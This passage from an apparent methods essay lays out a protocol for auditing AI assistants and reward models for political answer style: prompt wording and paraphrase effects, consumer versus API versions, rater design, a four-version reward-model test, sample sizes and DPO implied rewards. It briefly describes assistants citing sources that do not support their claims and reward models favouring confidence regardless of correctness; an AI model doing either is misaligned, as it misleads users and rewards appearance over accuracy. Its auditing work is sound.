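| **Belief-styled** | For an increase | "My gut tells me that businesses can afford to pay people properly." |

If an assistant uses more evidence after the evidence-styled versions than after the belief-styled ones, it may be copying the user's style, or it may just be discussing the study the user mentioned. To separate these two explanations, the team can score each answer again without the sentences about that study.

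### Wording as a source of error

Small choices in prompt wording can produce a result that looks like a property of the model. Chalkidis compared template prompts, such as "What is your opinion on X?", with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to resemble real ones. Both sets covered the same topics and included neutral versions. Three other models rated the political lean of GPT 5.4 mini's answers on a scale from −2 to +2.

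On neutral prompts, the two methods' results differed by 0.42 points on average. The largest gaps were on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When asked for information about climate change, the model leaned 1.63 points toward urgent action with the templates, but only 0.39 points with the more natural prompts. The neutral template contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and the model seems to have responded as if this implied that the problem is serious.

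Natural prompts are therefore the better choice, and a model can write them. Three people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to type them, and they put real prompts first 39.2% of the time, model-written prompts 36.1%, and templates 24.7%. Chalkidis told the writing model to make both sides equally intense, and this audit should do the same. Chalkidis also let the model express a political side by citing an authority sympathetic to it, which would spoil the belief-styled questions here because an appeal to authority is a kind of evidence.

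An audit should paraphrase even natural prompts. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues using five methods, with three paraphrases for each. They also reversed some questions, for example asking both whether Russia was justified in starting the war and whether it was unjustified, which exposes models that tend to say yes to anything. The models kept the same position under every method in only 118 of 216 cases.

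For a political questionnaire, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, went further and sampled 300 combinations of instructions, languages, answer formats and other features for each model. They chose the combinations so that each feature varied almost independently of the others, which let them estimate how much each one contributed to the results. Instructions, language and answer format all had a significant influence. Their basic calculation also works for a style score:

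> total variance = average variance among repeated answers to one wording + variance between the averages of different wordings

If the second part is large, a score from a single wording says little about the assistant.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used seven different prompts to have models react to politicians' posts, and excluded cases in which a model both supported and opposed the same post. Excluding these cases makes sense for finding a model's settled positions, but an audit of style should keep inconsistent answers because users receive those too.

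With 60 topics, five versions, three paraphrases and two repetitions, each system would write 1,800 answers.

### Choosing the systems

The audit should test each assistant both on its public website or app and through the developer interface (API), which lets programmers send questions to the model directly. The answers can differ because companies add system prompts, search and filters to their consumer products. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that system prompts can noticeably affect how even-handed a model is. The API is easier to control, but most people use the consumer version.

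Consumer versions also change without notice. For Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, five configurations of Mistral, Gemini and Claude rated 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

- After Mistral replaced its chat interface, the model's stated confidence in its ratings of the presidents' actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments became three to four times longer.
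- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
- For five days before the release of a newer model, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings and used more words of doubt. Nothing in the interface showed a change.

Mistral's chatbot changed so much between early September and October that results from early September alone would have been out of date by October. Even without such changes, the same chatbot's ratings differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points between two runs on the same day, on a scale from −5 to +5. Auditors should therefore run the audit for several weeks, ask every system the same questions on the same days, and start a new chat for each question. They should also record the date and ask each model when its training data ends, although its answer is only weak evidence.

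The results will apply only to the languages tested. Urman and Makhortykh, whose study Timoneda cites, found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English.

To find out how training affects style, the team also needs a model whose developer has published the version from each training stage. The Allen Institute for AI has done this for OLMo 2, with a base model, a version tuned on example answers and a version with preference training. Asking all three the same questions would show at which stage the style changes. The base model does not reliably answer questions, so the team would have to put a few sample questions and answers before each question. The model will tend to imitate the samples' style, so the team should use several sets in different styles and give the same sets to all three versions.

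### Scoring the answers

Existing style scores can count reported opinions and corrections as intuition-based language, so raters should first mark whether each sentence is in the assistant's own voice or reports someone else's view. "Raising the minimum wage is basic fairness" is in the assistant's voice, while "supporters call it basic fairness" reports a view. Raters then score the two kinds separately. OpenAI's bias test makes the same distinction for political opinions.

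For evidence and intuition, the team can start from the prompt that Aroyehun and colleagues published, with four changes that address its weaknesses for assistants:

- Replace the label "evidence-free" with "intuition-based".
- Show the rater the user's question.
- Rate the whole answer, including any list of sources, instead of short passages.
- Rate moral argument on a third scale.

The audit report should give both ratings as well as the difference between them, because the difference alone doesn't show whether an answer is high on both or low on both.

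An audit should rate how confidently an answer states its main claim, separately from whether it presents opposing arguments. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the published materials for its bias test, includes a five-point hedging scale that counts both opposing arguments and statements of uncertainty. An assistant that explains both sides with complete confidence could therefore get a high hedging score.

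A word count can serve as a check. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides short lists of hedges ("perhaps", "might", "unclear") and strengthening words ("clearly", "definitely"). Its method excludes a word if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as confident. The lists leave out "I think" and "suggest", which an audit of political answers would need. The count also includes words inside quotations, so the team should apply it only to sentences in the assistant's voice.

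Three models from different developers should do the rating, and none of those developers should have made an assistant being audited. Chalkidis followed this rule by using models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia to judge answers from OpenAI and xAI models.

High agreement between the raters is not enough to show that they are right. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether two answers were even-handed in 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar test agreed in 85%. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders who usually said "even-handed" would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. Anthropic's grading instructions cover statistics and expert testimony, but they combine these with emotional resonance and other qualities in one verdict on which answer is better. The audit could reuse the wording, but would have to split the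 verdict into separate ratings.

People should therefore rate a sample of about 600 answers, with five raters each, roughly as in the study of Congress. A much smaller sample leaves too much doubt. Osman and colleagues checked their judge on 35 comments that models had written about posts, and it was correct on 28, or 80%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 64% to 90%.

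The sample should include enough answers from assistants, because labelers who agree on human text may agree less on assistants' answers. In the persuasion audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, two experts' labels for Reddit comments had a kappa of 0.906 when every technique was weighted equally, much higher than for the models' replies.

Finally, the team has to check facts. For each citation, someone should check whether the source exists and supports the claim. A model with web search can check most of the other claims, with people reviewing a sample. The team should report both the number of false claims per answer and the share of claims that are false.

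Assistants will sometimes decline to take a position. Chalkidis left outright refusals out of the averages, while Timoneda treated them as a separate result. Timoneda's approach is better here, because an assistant that cites research whenever it answers, but answers only half the questions, serves users differently from one that always answers.

### Comparing assistants with people

The Reddit users in the comparison by Poungpeth and colleagues were writing for an audience that votes on comments, and they had read the full post instead of a one-sentence question. For a closer comparison, the team could pay people to answer the audit's own questions in about 150 words and ask the assistants for answers of the same length. One group would answer from memory, and a second group with relevant knowledge could search for sources. Both groups would need supervision because some people would probably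 use a chatbot without it.

The assistants should also answer without a length limit, since a limit may make them leave out sources. The answers without a limit would show how the assistants normally behave, and those with a limit would allow a fair comparison.

The human answers would also serve as the fixed set of comparison texts that an EMI score needs. A score of 0 would then mean that an assistant's answers have the same balance of evidence-based and intuition-based language as a typical human answer to the same questions, and a score of 1 would mean that they are one standard deviation more evidence-based.

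If the score is high but many citations do not support their claims, the assistant is imitating research. If the consumer version scores higher than the API version, the most likely cause is search or the system prompt. If scores are high on empirical questions but close to people's scores on moral ones, the assistant is adjusting to the question, as a careful person would.

### Four versions of each answer

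To test a reward model, the team writes four answers to each question. Two use evidence and two use intuition, with one confident and one hedged version of each. All four have the same conclusion and length.

Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. If a language model rewrites a hedged answer to sound confident, it may also fix a typo, and the reward model may prefer the new version because of the typo. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The model first makes the hedged answer confident, then turns that new version back into a hedged one. Both rewritten versions now lack the typo, so the researchers compare them with each other and ignore the original:

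> effect of confidence = reward(confident rewrite) − reward(hedged rewrite of the confident rewrite)

The errors cancel out on average if the model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and these changes add the same amount to the reward however confident the answer is. Both assumptions seem plausible for confidence but fail for evidence, because turning a gut feeling into a research summary adds names and numbers, while the reverse removes them.

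People should therefore write the evidence-based and intuition-based versions, using real studies, and leave only the changes in confidence to a model. They should also make both versions equally specific, because otherwise the reward model might score the research summary higher only because it is more detailed. A shopkeeper's story, for example, can include a street name, the number of employees and a date.

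The next step is to check that each rewrite changed the intended feature and little else. *RewardExplainer* used two models to score each edit on this from 1 to 10, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits. The new test should use judges that did not write the rewrites, along with human readers who do not know which version is which.

### The equation and an example

The team gives every answer to the reward model and fits this equation to the scores:

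> reward = question effect + a(evidence) + b(confidence) + c(evidence × confidence)

"Evidence" is 1 for an evidence-based answer and 0 for an intuition-based one. "Confidence" is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. Their product is 1 only when an answer is both evidence-based and confident.

The question effect is the score of the hedged, intuition-based answer. It varies by question and includes the effect of anything that all four answers share, including their political conclusion. Coefficient a is the gain from using evidence when both answers are hedged, and b is the gain from confidence when both are intuition-based. Coefficient c shows whether the two gains depend on each other. If c is negative, confidence adds less to an evidence-based answer than to an intuition-based one.

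Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to four answers about the minimum wage:

| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Intuition-based** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **Evidence-based** | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The question effect is 1.0. Evidence adds 0.6 to the hedged answer, so a = 0.6, and confidence adds 1.2 to the intuition-based answer, so b = 1.2. These add up to 2.8 for the confident, evidence-based answer, but its actual score is 2.5, so c = −0.3.

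This reward model scores evidence-based answers higher than intuition-based ones at either level of confidence. Among confident answers, the difference is a + c = 0.3 points, which gives the evidence-based answer a 57% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. But the confident appeal to intuition scores 0.6 points higher than the hedged summary of research, which gives it a 65% chance. Someone who compared only these two answers would wrongly conclude that the model rewards intuition, when it is rewarding confidence.

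The following patterns would have different meanings:

| Result across many questions | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **a and a + c are both positive** | The model prefers evidence, whether the answers are hedged or confident |
| **a and a + c are both negative** | It prefers intuition in both cases |
| **b is positive, a and c are near zero** | It rewards confidence and does not care about the kind of support |
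| **a + c is negative, b is positive, and b is larger than a** | Confident intuition gets the highest score of the four |

Only the last result would directly support the idea that a reward model favors confident intuitive framing. Because reward models use different scales, results can be compared between models by sign but not by size.

A positive b is not always a fault, because confidence may be appropriate in a correct answer. The test should therefore include some questions with known answers, and add four versions that reach the wrong conclusion. According to Fein and colleagues, an unbiased reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a direct incorrect one. If a model also scores confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, its preference for confidence does not depend on correctness.

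### How many questions the test needs

The most important comparison is between the confident evidence-based answer and the confident intuition-based one, and the team should name it as such before seeing any scores. If the reward model has no preference, it will choose the evidence in about 50% of pairs. Suppose that it really chooses it in 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs:

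> n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 190 pairs, and detecting a 52% preference would take about 4,900.

A smaller test can easily miss a weak preference. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) compared reward scores for matched pairs of answers to 353 coding problems. Its win rates had a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a result of 55% would have been barely distinguishable from chance. It counted a tie as half a win. Its reward model produced no ties, but its language-model judges, which gave whole-number scores, tied on up to a fifth of the pairs.

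The 780 pairs also have to be independent, so they should come from 780 different questions. Ten rewrites of the same answers about the minimum wage would mostly repeat one another. If pairs about the same question had a correlation of 0.5, 78 questions with ten pairs each would give about as much information as 142 independent pairs. So the 60 topics in the assistant audit are not enough, and the team would have to write 3,120 answers, four for each of 780 questions.

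The equation uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, so it may detect an effect with fewer questions. But a few extreme scores can distort the usual significance tests. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, a program randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each question's difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If this almost never happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real average.

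### From the reward model to the assistant

How a reward model's preference changes an assistant depends on the model being trained. If that model never appeals to common sense, for example, training has no such appeals to reward. Even a clear preference in the reward model therefore does not show how the assistant will change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show this either. In the proof, two reward models get exactly the same test results in every case, yet switching from one to the other improves the trained assistant in some cases and makes it worse in others.

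A next step that takes little compute would be to let the tuned model write 16 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward. If the chosen answers were more confident or less evidence-based than the average of the 16, the reward model could push this assistant in that direction.

The team could then look for the same change in the published training stages. OLMo 2 complicates this, because its preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO). This method learns from the same kind of comparisons, as Timoneda notes, but without a separate reward model. The four-version test still works, because DPO implies a score for every answer:

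> implied reward = β × log(probability of the answer after DPO / probability before DPO)

The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for all answers to a question, and the question effect in the equation absorbs it.

If the implied reward favored confident intuition and the assistant's answers moved the same way during preference training, that would be strong evidence that this training caused the change. If the reward test showed a preference but the answers stayed the same, training did not pass that preference on to the assistant. If the style had already changed in the version tuned on example answers, the examples would be the more likely cause.

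### What outsiders cannot learn about closed systems

Researchers can run only the first half of this protocol on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the companies have not released these assistants' reward models, preference data or earlier training stages. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced a given behavior.

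Anthropic, for example, has published some of the character traits it rewards when training Claude, and one of them includes the sentence "I strive to present objective data". If Claude cited more data than other assistants, this trait would be an obvious explanation, but only Anthropic could test it by training a version without the trait and comparing the two.

Closed systems also limit developers when they test each other's models. Anthropic's graders use the probability that Claude assigns to each possible rating, but OpenAI does not provide these probabilities for GPT-5. To compare the two graders on opposing perspectives, Anthropic had to lower the probability threshold for counting Claude's rating as a yes from 0.5 to 0.1. Some of the agreement between the graders therefore comes from that adjustment.

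Outsiders can repeat more of Anthropic's audit than of OpenAI's. Anthropic has released its test questions, which include 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and its full instructions for graders. OpenAI's design is also useful, including the reference answers that guide its grader, but the company has published only an outline of its grading instructions. Outsiders also cannot repeat OpenAI's estimate of bias in real ChatGPT conversations, because they do not have the conversations.

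A developer could close much of this gap without releasing its reward model. Outside researchers could send the developer the 3,120 answers in random order, without labels, and the developer would return the reward model's score for each. The researchers would need to keep the answers private until then, so that nobody could adjust the reward model to fit them.
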